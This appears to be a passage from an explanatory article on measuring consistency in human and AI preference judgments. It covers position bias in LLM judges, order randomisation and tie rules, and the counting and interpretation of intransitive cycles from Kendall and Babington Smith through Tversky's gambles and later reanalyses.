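Some of the contrast comes from the difference in measures alone. Claude Opus 4.6 had a directional bias of only 0.004 on MT-Bench, but it failed at least 24% of the swaps on advertising pairs, because no judge failed fewer. Both results can be true because a judge that reverses on 30% of pairs, half of them toward each slot, has no directional bias.

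The advertising figure also includes changes between a tie and a preference. The prompt told judges to answer "Tie" when uncertain, and a tie counted as an error unless it stayed a tie after the swap. The 50% limit no longer applies, because a judge that picked at random among three answers would fail two thirds of swaps. Ai and colleagues ran each order only once, so some of the 31% is probably ordinary variation between runs.

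A difference of a few hundredths in directional bias between two judges probably means little. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench. If there were no ties, that would require reversals on at least 11.4% of pairs, but its verdict changed after only 7.7% of swaps. The bias and the reversal rate come from separate tests, which may treat ties differently.

How close the two responses are in quality also matters. The advertising pairs are about as close as pairs can be, since they differ only in the placement of one short passage and its local wording. Norman and colleagues also compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, a harder test whose questions have objectively correct answers. Across 16 judges, the median share of verdicts that changed after a swap was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. One response in each JudgeBench pair is better, but the pair is effectively a near-tie for a judge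 that can't tell which. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two judges that agreed best with the correct answers, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Order swaps usually affect newer models less. On the pairs in Lukassen and colleagues' study, the judges from 2026 changed at most 6 more verdicts per 100 when the order was swapped than when the same comparison was repeated. Of two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, one changed 37 more and the other 21 more. Easy pairs don't explain the improvement, because the newer judges agreed with the datasets' labels on only 72% to 80% of the original pairs.

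Even so, the result shows that any position effect is small, but doesn't rule one out. Lukassen and colleagues called a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 5 per 100. Their measure can also understate the effect in a judge whose verdicts vary when the same comparison is repeated. In the slot-bonus model, the difference between the two rates of change on a pair is the square of the gap between A's chances of being picked in the first and second slots. A judge that picks A 65% of the time in one slot and 35% in the other has a gap of 30 percentage points but would score only 9 per 100. Lukassen and colleagues consider this error small for their judges, which repeated more than 90% of their verdicts.

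The plain repeat is still valuable. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9.3% of its verdicts on this set when given exactly the same prompt again. With only swaps, all of those changes would have looked like position effects.

A model's size predicts its directional bias less reliably than its age does. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125, and the small Qwen 3 8B had the highest, at 0.192. But GPT-5.4 had a higher bias (0.083) than GPT-5.4-mini (0.013). Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in seven models, including both GPT-5.4 versions, so these models may behave differently in normal use.

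Reasoning before the verdict may reduce position bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested ordinary judges, which wrote a short explanation first, and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. All eight typed models had a position bias, with up to 24 extra changes per 100. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which had no such bias as an ordinary judge. The cause may be the missing explanation, the extra training or the different form of the request.

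The task can affect order bias as much as the choice of model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest directional bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. Of the 908 SummEval pairs where its verdict depended on the order, it chose the second slot both times on 794 and the first slot both times on one. The rest followed neither pattern. In the notation above, Zhang and colleagues' estimate corresponds to a b of −4.7, at which the model would pick the second of two equally good summaries 99% of the time. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same calculation gives 55%. The two studies used different prompts as well as different texts, so comparing them can't establish why Haiku 4.5 did so much worse on summaries.

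Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable judge in Ayyagari's repeated runs, which kept the order fixed. Qwen 3 8B likewise had the highest agreement between repeated runs in Norman and colleagues' study (0.992 out of 1), despite having the largest directional bias. Developers who only repeat runs in the same order may therefore end up favoring judges with position effects.

### Random order

Asking a judge to ignore the order doesn't reliably prevent position bias. Lukassen and colleagues' prompt included this instruction, and all eight typed decision models still showed the bias.

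The easiest precaution is to randomise the order of the responses, so that a position effect can't systematically favour one model. Order matters in benchmarks too. The dataset that Lukassen and colleagues adapted always put the better response first, so a judge that favoured the first slot would have appeared accurate. They shuffled the order within each pair before testing.

Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't correct individual answers. With a score difference of 3 and a bonus of 1 for the first slot, the better response wins 98% of the time in the first slot and 88% in the second, or 93% on average. Without a position effect, it would win 95%. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the shuffled answers would estimate the difference as 2.6 instead of 3, and a true difference of 1 as 0.8. The ranking stays the same, but the estimated scores are closer together, and errors in individual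 answers can still produce cycles.

If a project records which response came first, it can estimate and remove the bonus. Ai and colleagues did this for their human judgments by adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. A single bonus for each judge is a strong assumption, though. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a bonus estimated on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another.

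### Both orders

Developers can also run an AI judge in both orders and average the two probabilities. In the slot-bonus model, the average always favors the better response, even if the bonus is far larger than the difference in quality. For example, if b is −4.7 and the score difference is 1, the better response has a 2% chance of being preferred in the first slot and a 99.7% chance in the second. The average is 51%, which favors the better response only slightly.

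For the typed decision models, averaging changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. The gain was modest because position changes the winner mainly on close pairs. Averaging also doubled the cost, but these models are cheap enough that this rarely matters.

Asking every human annotator to judge each pair in both orders is expensive, and some will remember their first answer. A project that already collects several judgments per pair can instead show each order to half of the annotators at no extra cost. The position effects then largely cancel in the average if the two halves have similar position biases, but they still affect each annotator's own answers.

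### Ties when the verdicts differ

Many AI judges return only a verdict. If a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, averaging the two verdicts gives each response half a win, the same as a tie. Awuni and colleagues handled reversals this way. The rule is cautious, but it discards correct verdicts on clear pairs.

For the clear pair from before, with a score difference of 3 and a bonus of 1, a single verdict in random order is right 93% of the time and wrong 7%. Under the tie rule, the outcome is right 86% of the time, a tie 13% and wrong 0.2%. Counting ties as misses lowers accuracy by about 7 points, even though the pair has an obvious winner, while counting them as half right leaves average accuracy unchanged.

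A strong position effect makes the loss much worse. When b is −4.7, the same clear pair ends in a tie 85% of the time, although a judge with no position effect would get it right 95% of the time.

The discarded verdicts can also hide other patterns. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour responses from their own model family. With reversed pairs counted as ties, judges gave those responses 6.7 points more support. On pairs where the verdict held in both orders, the difference was 21.1 points. They caution that the 21.1 figure isn't a corrected estimate, since the stable pairs are a selected group and Qwen contributed far more of them than Gemma did. But more than half of the pairs had reversed and, as ties, could not contribute to the 6.7-point difference.

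Ties produced by this rule also differ from an annotator's "about the same", because they include both near-ties and pairs with a clear winner that went to a judge with a strong position effect. Developers can separate the two by running each order several times. If the judge picks A every time in one order and B every time in the other, its verdict depends on position. If its verdicts vary within each order, the pair is more likely to be a near-tie.

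## Counting cycles in one annotator's choices

Repeats and order swaps require an annotator to judge the same pair twice. Cycles can appear without any repeated judgments, as long as the annotator has compared three responses to the same request in all three pairs.

### Transitivity with and without ties

An annotator's choices are transitive if, having picked A over B and B over C, the annotator also picks A over C. Without a tie option, each of the three pairs has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations. Six of these rank the three responses and two are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), so an annotator who clicks at random produces a cycle on a quarter of triples on average.

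When annotators can call ties, there is more than one reasonable definition of a contradiction. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses the rule that if A beats B, and B beats or ties with C, then A must beat C. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) classifies triples the same way. Both would count it as a contradiction if an annotator ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C.

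But a tie may mean only that the annotator sees no difference. If A is slightly clearer than B, and B slightly clearer than C, the annotator may miss both differences but notice the larger one between A and C. Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons*, had people compare items such as films, gave them a "no preference" option, and required only the preferences to be transitive, not the ties.

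| Answers on the three pairs | Combinations | Ties must be transitive | Only preferences must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties, a ranking | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| No ties, a cycle | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| One tie, third response beats both or loses to both | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| One tie, A over B, B over C, A tied with C | 6 | Fail | Fail |
| Two ties and one preference | 6 | Fail | Pass |
| Three ties | 1 | Pass | Pass |

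Someone who chooses at random among the three answers passes 13 times out of 27 (48%) under the stricter definition and 19 times out of 27 (70%) under the looser one.

### Counting cycles from win totals

In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith published a way to count cycles without inspecting every triple. It applies when one person has compared all n items in every possible pair, with no ties. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats both of the others. An item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of items it beat. All remaining triples are cycles:

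cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items.

Suppose an annotator compares five responses in all ten pairs. A wins four comparisons, B and C win two each, and D and E win one each. Of the ten triples, A beats both other responses in six, B and C do so in one each, and D and E in none. The remaining 10 − 8 = 2 triples are cycles.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest possible number. For n responses, the maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five responses the maximum is 5, so this annotator, with two cycles, scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

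A coefficient of 0.6 is hardly better than chance. Random answers to the ten pairs from five responses average 2.5 cycles, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible sets of answers, 480 contain two cycles or fewer, so an annotator who answers at random scores 0.6 or higher about 47% of the time. Random answers give a perfect score 12% of the time, but this falls to 2% with six responses and 15 pairs.

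The coefficient also depends on the number of responses. For random answers it averages 0.5 with five responses, 0.375 with six and 0.25 with ten. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that it approaches 1 − 4r as the number of responses grows, where r is the share of triples that are cycles. For random answers, r averages 25% regardless of the number of responses, so it is easier to use when comparing annotators who judged different numbers of responses.

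A single odd choice can create several cycles. In Kendall and Babington Smith's own example, reproduced in software documentation from the University of Tübingen, a dog chose between six foods. Its choices contained five cycles out of a possible eight, which is the average for random choices. Four of the five involved the choice of apple over meat, because meat beat the other four foods and all four beat apple. If the dog had chosen meat over apple, there would have been only one cycle, and the coefficient would have been 0.875 instead of 0.375. The two cycles in the five-response example also share a choice, and reversing it would remove both.

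### A cut-off for paying crowd workers

In *Quadrant of Euphoria*, Chen, Chang and colleagues used transitivity to decide which crowd workers to pay. Workers compared every pair of versions of an audio or video clip, such as recordings with different amounts of lost data, and chose the better one. The transitivity satisfaction rate is the number of triples that satisfy transitivity divided by the number to which transitivity may apply. Workers were paid for a run of comparisons only if their rate for it was at least 0.8.

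How strict the cut-off is depends on how consistency is counted. If each triple counts once, an annotator who clicks at random averages 0.75, just short of the cut-off. The alternative is to count chains, which are pairs of choices, such as A over B and B over C, that together imply a third, A over C. A chain holds if the annotator also makes that third choice. A ranked triple contains one chain, which holds, while a cycle contains three, which all fail. Four random triples include, on average, three rankings and one cycle, so three chains hold and three fail, for a rate of 0.5.

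The published results fit only the second method. Wu, Chen and colleagues found in *Crowdsourcing Multimedia QoE Evaluation* that the rates of suspicious runs clustered between 0.4 and 0.5. These studies used six clips, which form 20 triples, and at most eight of those can be cycles. A rate that counted each triple once could therefore never fall below 0.6.

When the score counts chains, a run with one cycle scores 19/22, or 0.86, and a run with two scores 18/24, or 0.75. A run can therefore contain at most one cycle and still pass the 0.8 cut-off, which gives someone clicking at random about a 5% chance of being paid. If the score counted each triple once, a run could pass with up to four cycles, and about 40% of random clickers would be paid.

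Wu and colleagues later derived a cut-off rate of 0.75 from 1,094 runs. They labeled a run suspicious if the worker went against the consensus on any of the five most distinct pairs, or made the last two choices unusually fast. They then looked for the rate that best separated suspicious runs from the others. In one study comparing six compression levels of the same song, 128 of 262 runs fell below the cut-off and were left out of the results.

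Some of those workers may have been doing their best. A listener who hears no difference between the four best versions and guesses will produce two cycles 37.5% of the time, and so won't be paid under the 0.8 rule. In one of Chen and colleagues' video studies, supervised laboratory participants reached 0.8 in only 69% of runs, and crowd workers did so little more than half as often. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the clips were hard to tell apart.

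Both papers argue that workers can't systematically cheat the rate because the clips appear in random order. This precaution is essential because if a project always put the lower-numbered response on the left, an annotator who always clicked left would produce a ranking with no cycles.

### Trained assessors and pooled crowd answers

Trained people can be almost perfectly transitive. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees with experience judging web pages to decide which of two pages was more relevant to a search query, with no option for a tie. There were 51 queries with about 12 pages each. The assessors' choices were transitive more than 99% of the time on average, and at least 98% of the time for every assessor. Yet when one assessor preferred a page, another agreed only about 76% of the time, so most of their disagreements were probably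 stable differences of opinion.

The procedure may have helped assessors stay consistent. The preferred page stayed on the screen for the next comparison, which made the previous choice easy to remember. Assessors could also mark a page as "bad", which kept it from appearing again and so from being part of a later contradiction.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tested whether this also holds for crowd workers. For each of 12 queries, they took 12 documents, giving 66 pairs and 220 triples. At least three workers judged each pair. When workers had to pick a winner, 96% of triples were transitive (91% to 100% across queries), but only 75% were (60% to 93%) when workers could also call the documents equivalent.

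Hui and Berberich's 96% is a share of triples, while Carterette and colleagues' 99% is a share of chains. Counted by chains, the 96% becomes 0.96 / (0.96 + 3 × 0.04), or 89%, so the two results are further apart than they look.

The two studies also measured different things. Because individual workers had completed too few triples, Hui and Berberich combined the workers' answers on each pair by a weighted majority vote and looked for cycles in the results. Voting can remove one worker's slips, but it can create cycles that no worker has. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each ranking is transitive, but two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So neither crowd figure measures how consistent the individual workers were.

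The drop from 96% to 75% is partly because random answers are less often transitive with ties. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, the 2020 proposal to test annotators this way, gives the chance rates as 75% without ties and 48% with them. Correcting for chance in the same way as kappa still leaves a drop, from 0.84 without ties to 0.52 with them.

The definition of transitivity explains most of the rest. Transitivity held in 98% of triples without ties, 90% of those with one tie, and only 32% of those with two or three. On average, 56 of the 220 triples per query failed, and about 44 of these consisted of two ties and one preference. The looser definition allows those 44, which raises transitivity to about 95%, almost the same as without ties. Workers also hardly agreed on which pairs were ties. When Hui and Berberich merged the two kinds of preference into one category,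 leaving only ties and preferences, kappa was 0.07.

### Why preference datasets contain so few triples

Most of these calculations are impossible on a typical preference dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains judgments on 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Each sample has only two responses, so no annotator can compare all three pairs in a triple, however many samples they judge.

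More responses per request help in counting cycles only if the same annotator judges enough of the pairs. Pokharel and colleagues note that if an annotator judges each pair with probability p, independently of the others, they judge all three pairs in a triple with probability p³. An annotator who judges 40% of the pairs therefore completes about 6.4% of the triples. When there was no tie option, Hui and Berberich's workers judged an average of 55 of the 792 pairs across the 12 queries. If those pairs were spread at random, each worker would have completed about one triple out of 2,640.

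Some datasets have several pairs per question but can't contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million preferences on 300,000 questions, mostly from a collection based on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes. That collection treats one comment as preferred to another if it was written later but has a higher score. If A has a later date and a higher score than B, and B has a later date and a higher score than C, then A must have a later date and a higher score than C. These preferences would pass any transitivity test, even if every voter had been inconsistent.

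*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. Without one, it is hard to know how often careful people produce cycles when they compare chatbot responses.

### What it costs to create triples

A project can create a triple by adding a third response to an existing pair and having the same annotator compare it with each of the other two. This takes two extra comparisons, while repeating the original comparison takes one.

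A triple is also less likely to expose an inconsistent annotator. Suppose an annotator picks the better response with probability p on every pair. One kind of cycle requires two correct choices and one error, and the other requires one correct choice and two errors. The chance of a cycle is therefore

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

If an annotator independently picks the better response with probability p in each of three pairs, the chance of a changed answer on a repeat is 2p(1 − p), twice the chance of a cycle. In practice the gap is often larger, because the best and worst of the three responses are easier to tell apart than the other pairs. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 13% chance of a cycle. Repeating a random one of the three pairs would give a different answer 33% of the time.

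Suppose a company wants to tell annotators who pick the better response 95% of the time from those who do so 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of misclassifying either kind. For each annotator, it needs about 170 repeats or about 370 separate triples, which require 740 extra comparisons. Hui and Berberich's workers took 34 seconds on average to choose between two web pages. At that speed, the repeats would take each annotator 1.6 hours and the triples 7 hours.

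Comparing more responses per request yields more triples per comparison. Four responses give 4 triples from 6 comparisons, six give 20 from 15, and twelve give 220 from 66. These triples overlap, as the dog's choices show, so 20 triples from one set of six responses carry less information than 20 separate ones. The 66 comparisons could also have covered 66 different requests. But each extra comparison adds a new preference to the dataset, while repeating a comparison only measures an old one again.

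Some methods skip these comparisons by assuming transitivity. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, a sorting algorithm infers A over C. Carterette and colleagues calculated that such an algorithm could sort 15 web pages with about 40 judgments instead of 105, if every page marked "bad" also counted as worse than the rest. But an inferred answer can't contradict the answers it came from, so it can't reveal a cycle. To save judgments and still test for cycles, a project has to collect complete triples on a sample first.

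### Cycles in place of repeated items

*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* recommends this kind of sample and proposes testing transitivity instead of repeating items. Annotators wouldn't need a second session, wouldn't get tired or careless from judging the same items again, and couldn't pass by remembering an earlier answer to the same pair.

The proposal includes no data, and it has two acknowledged limits that rule out much of preference annotation. First, according to the proposal, the measure is unsuitable for choices without ties, because random answers are already transitive 75% of the time. This objection seems too strong, since enough triples can still separate a careful annotator from a random one. The second limit is more serious because it affects judgments of overall quality, which most preference projects ask for. An annotator making such judgments may prefer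 A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for tone. By the proposal's own account, such a cycle isn't strictly a failure of stability.

Cycles and changed answers are different failures. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge who invents a random ranking for each session and sticks to it throughout. This judge never produces a cycle, but the rankings from different sessions are unrelated. Another judge could give the same cyclic answers every time.

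Their experiments with AI judges suggest that this matters in practice. Three small open models decided which of two homeless households, or which of two emergency patients, should have priority. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient of consistence on all four datasets. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest on three of them, yet its rankings were the most similar between runs on all four. Each run used a different random sample of pairs, so the similarity of the rankings doesn't measure self-agreement alone.

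Fewer cycles don't guarantee better answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, AI judges that ranked pairs were more accurate when they reasoned step by step first, but also produced more intransitive results. A low cycle count doesn't show that a single set of scores fits the answers well, either. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) reports that Kendall and Babington Smith's test often misses a poor fit because it uses only triples.

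When annotators already compare several responses to the same request, counting cycles requires no extra annotation and can catch random clicking in the first session. When each request has only one pair of responses, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, researchers can check consistency by repeating pairs but not by counting cycles.

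## What a cycle means

An annotator who picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have guessed on a close pair, or may be following a rule that produces the same cycle every time. If the three answers came from different people, or from one person on different days, perhaps nobody held all three preferences at once.

### Cycles from noise

The Bradley-Terry model can't fit a stable cycle, but it predicts many accidental ones. Suppose an annotator picks A over B and B over C 60% of the time each, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The odds multiply in this model, so the annotator picks A over C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. The chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31, or 11%. The opposite cycle has a chance of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, which is also 11%. About 22% of such triples therefore contain a cycle, compared with 25% if the annotator chose at random. The figure falls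 to 15% if the annotator picks the better response in each adjacent pair 70% of the time, 7.5% at 80%, and 2% at 90%.

The two directions are equally likely whatever the scores. Let x, y and z be e raised to the scores of A, B and C, so that P(A over B) = x / (x + y). If the three answers are independent,

P(A over B) × P(B over C) × P(C over A) = xyz / ((x + y)(y + z)(z + x)).

For the opposite cycle, the numerator is y × z × x and the denominator is the same.

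A project could test the Bradley-Terry model by labeling the responses in each triple as short, medium and long, then counting the cycles in which short beats medium, medium beats long, and long beats short. Under the model, about half of all cycles should go this way. If 30 of 40 do, Bradley-Terry noise is a poor explanation, because it would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. The project has to choose the labels before looking at the annotators' answers, and the triples shouldn't share comparisons.

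An excess of cycles in one direction is evidence against the model, but the annotator may still have a consistent ranking. Suppose an annotator ranks A above B above C and slips on 20% of pairs, however far apart the responses are. Slipping only on A and C produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. The opposite cycle requires slips on the other two pairs but not on A and C, which has a chance of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%.

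Position effects can also make cycles in one direction more likely. If the first slot has a bonus of 1, and annotators see A first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, then the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A becomes e³, or about 20, times as likely as the reverse cycle. Randomising the order removes nearly all of this effect.

### A rule that produces the same cycle every time

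Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles that were not accidents. He used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so the chances of neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the larger prize, but to notice the large difference between a and e and choose the better chance of winning.

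He tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly chose that way in a preliminary session. Over five weekly sessions, they judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, yet chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, always in the predicted direction.

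Selecting participants this way is reasonable for showing that such people exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Of 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion on these gambles, but only six did when Tversky widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

An annotator could easily treat accuracy and length the same way. Take three responses to one question:

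| Response | Factual errors | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 words |
| B | 2 | 200 words |
| C | 1 | 300 words |

An annotator might pick the more accurate response if the two differ by more than one error, and the shorter one otherwise. A could then beat B, and B beat C, because each is the shorter of its pair, while C beats A because it has two fewer errors. This cycle wouldn't come from carelessness or indecision. The annotator would give the same answers on every repeat and after every order swap, so self-agreement would be 100%, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores would be equal for all three responses. The rule makes sense if the annotator can't count errors exactly and doesn't trust a difference of one.

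Ignoring small differences is only one way to get a cycle. Tversky proved that people who give each option an overall value and pick the higher one never produce cycles. People who compare options one attribute at a time and then add up the advantages can produce them, even if they count every difference. With three or more attributes, they are sure to avoid cycles only if each difference counts in strict proportion to its size. Annotation screens that show two responses side by side make it easy to compare accuracy with accuracy and length with length, so they may encourage this method.

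People may not recognise the rule behind their own choices. In a second experiment, where participants chose between college applicants, Tversky showed one participant the cycles in his answers, and the participant said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." After hearing the rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose and thought he had probably used it before. An analyst who accepted his first explanation would have corrected an answer that was not a mistake.

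### Pooled answers

A majority vote can produce a cycle even when no annotator's own ranking contains one, as with the three rankings in the previous section. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, this result, known as the Condorcet paradox, occurs in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. If the responses are so close that annotators guess on every comparison, a quarter of triples end in a majority cycle. Adding annotators doesn't lower that rate, since the majority of any odd number of coin tosses is equally likely to be heads or tails.

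The same thing can happen with one person's answers over time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week. Each time, the student offers two of three places, A, B and C, and the adviser picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Each day she has a clear ranking, but over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. An annotator who cares most about accuracy on one day and tone on another could produce the same pattern.

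### How common are genuine cycles?

Tversky tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the third rate to be at least as high as the larger of the first two. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because the first two rates determine the third. If the first two rates are both 60%, the third must be at least 50% under the weak condition, at least 60% under the strong condition, and about 69% under the model.

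A person can fail the stricter conditions and still have a clear overall order. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) accordingly distinguishes cyclic components from actual intransitivity. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. On balance they prefer A to B to C, but if they judge each pair once and independently, they will choose A over B, B over C and C over A 16% of the time, and the opposite cycle 9% of the time.

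Tversky reported that five of his eight participants significantly violated the weak condition. Statisticians later found a fault in his significance test, and a 1985 reanalysis reduced the count to one. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) applied newer methods and counted three.

Regenwetter and colleagues object to the condition itself, because the adviser violates it while always choosing from a ranking. They prefer a test that any mixture of rankings must pass. Whenever a ranking puts A over B and B over C, it also puts A over C. The first two must coincide on at least P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1 of occasions, so

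P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser just passes this test, known as the triangle inequality, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone with rates of 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails the triangle inequality. The sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce those rates.

By this standard, only one of Tversky's eight participants had a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they gave three sets of gambles to 18 unscreened students. Two of the 54 sets of answers had significant violations, both from the same student.

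However, even coin tosses satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. In one of the 54 sets, the answers satisfied every inequality even though 49 of 200 triples were cycles, almost exactly the number expected from coin tosses. Rankings could therefore explain any answers that pass, but the student may not have had any rankings.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, makes a more basic objection. Suppose a person goes through the three pairs 100 times, producing one cycle 66 times and the opposite cycle 34 times. Every round is intransitive, yet the rates are 66%, 66% and 34%, and adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 0.98. Overall rates can't distinguish this person from the adviser, so researchers have to keep the three answers from each round together.

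He also questioned the assumption that a person's repeated answers are independent. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds close together tended to match better than rounds far apart. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) responded that his tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and did not replicate within participants.

Birnbaum shows each pair twice in the same session and uses the reversals to estimate error rates. An 18% reversal rate, for example, implies an error rate of 10%. He then uses the error rates to predict how many cycles should occur by accident, and counts any surplus as genuine. Among 327 people choosing between versions of Tversky's gambles with much larger prizes, the method estimated that about 1% were truly intransitive on a triple. Birnbaum agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence for genuine cycles is weak, though he suspects that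 a few of the cycles Tversky found were real.

Two later analyses found more evidence of intransitive preferences. Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's data with four replications. The studies had 116 participants in total, but there was no data for 26 of them, whom the original researchers had screened out. For 41 participants, the evidence strongly favoured models in which their choice rates violate weak stochastic transitivity. For most of these, a model in which people weigh every difference explained the answers better than one in which they ignore small differences. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate noise from preference in two datasets, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations were genuine.

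The figure of 41 participants and Birnbaum's 1% only partly conflict. Birnbaum estimated how many people hold a cyclic preference within a session, while a person whose ranking changes between sessions can also violate weak stochastic transitivity. But changing rankings alone can't explain the results for 27 participants, for whom Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for models that also violate the triangle inequality. All five datasets used gambles designed to produce cycles, so the rate for ordinary pairs of chatbot responses could be much lower.

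If genuine cycles are rare, most cycles in annotation data will be accidental. Suppose 1% of annotators have a genuine cycle on a given triple and the rest produce accidental ones 13% of the time, the Bradley-Terry rate when adjacent responses differ by 1 point. About 7% of the observed cycles would then be genuine. The share rises to 55% among annotators who produce the same cycle in a second session, and to 95% among those who produce it again in a third. These figures assume that people with a genuine cycle produce it every time and that nobody remembers their earlier answers.

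### The money pump

In the classic argument against cyclic preferences, someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. They should be willing to pay a little each time to swap A for B, B for C, and C for A. They end up with A again but less money, and the trades can be repeated. According to Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), most theorists conclude that violating transitivity is irrational.

The argument works against a person who holds all three preferences at once and pays for each swap without looking ahead. It doesn't show that an observed cycle came from such a person. The adviser would pay to move to a nearer room each day, but she would get a shorter walk each time. An annotator who guessed on a near-tie may guess differently when the same swap comes up again. In a majority cycle, each of the three annotators would refuse one of the swaps.

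A cycle can do harm when a project picks a winner by knockout, even though annotators don't pay to exchange responses. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the response that sits out the first round always wins. Tversky made a similar point about choosing one applicant through a series of comparisons.

He still doubted that his participants were irrational. Rules like theirs save effort and usually give good results, as long as nobody designs the options to exploit them. That condition is harder to meet in annotation, because training pushes a language model toward whatever wins comparisons. Under the accuracy and length rule above, a model can move from response C to B and then to A, and the annotator will prefer each version to the one before. But the same annotator prefers C to A, so the model ends up with a worse response by the annotator's own judgment.

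### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of varied instructions. For each instruction, the judge compared responses from three language models in all three pairs. Xu and colleagues ran every pair twice in each order at temperature 0, averaged the judge's probabilities, and counted the instructions on which its preferences were not transitive.

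| Gap between best and middle model | Gap between middle and worst model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest when all three models were close, as we would expect if noise caused the cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly depended on the gaps between models and was not far below the 25% that coin tosses would give, which suggests that it could barely tell the responses apart.

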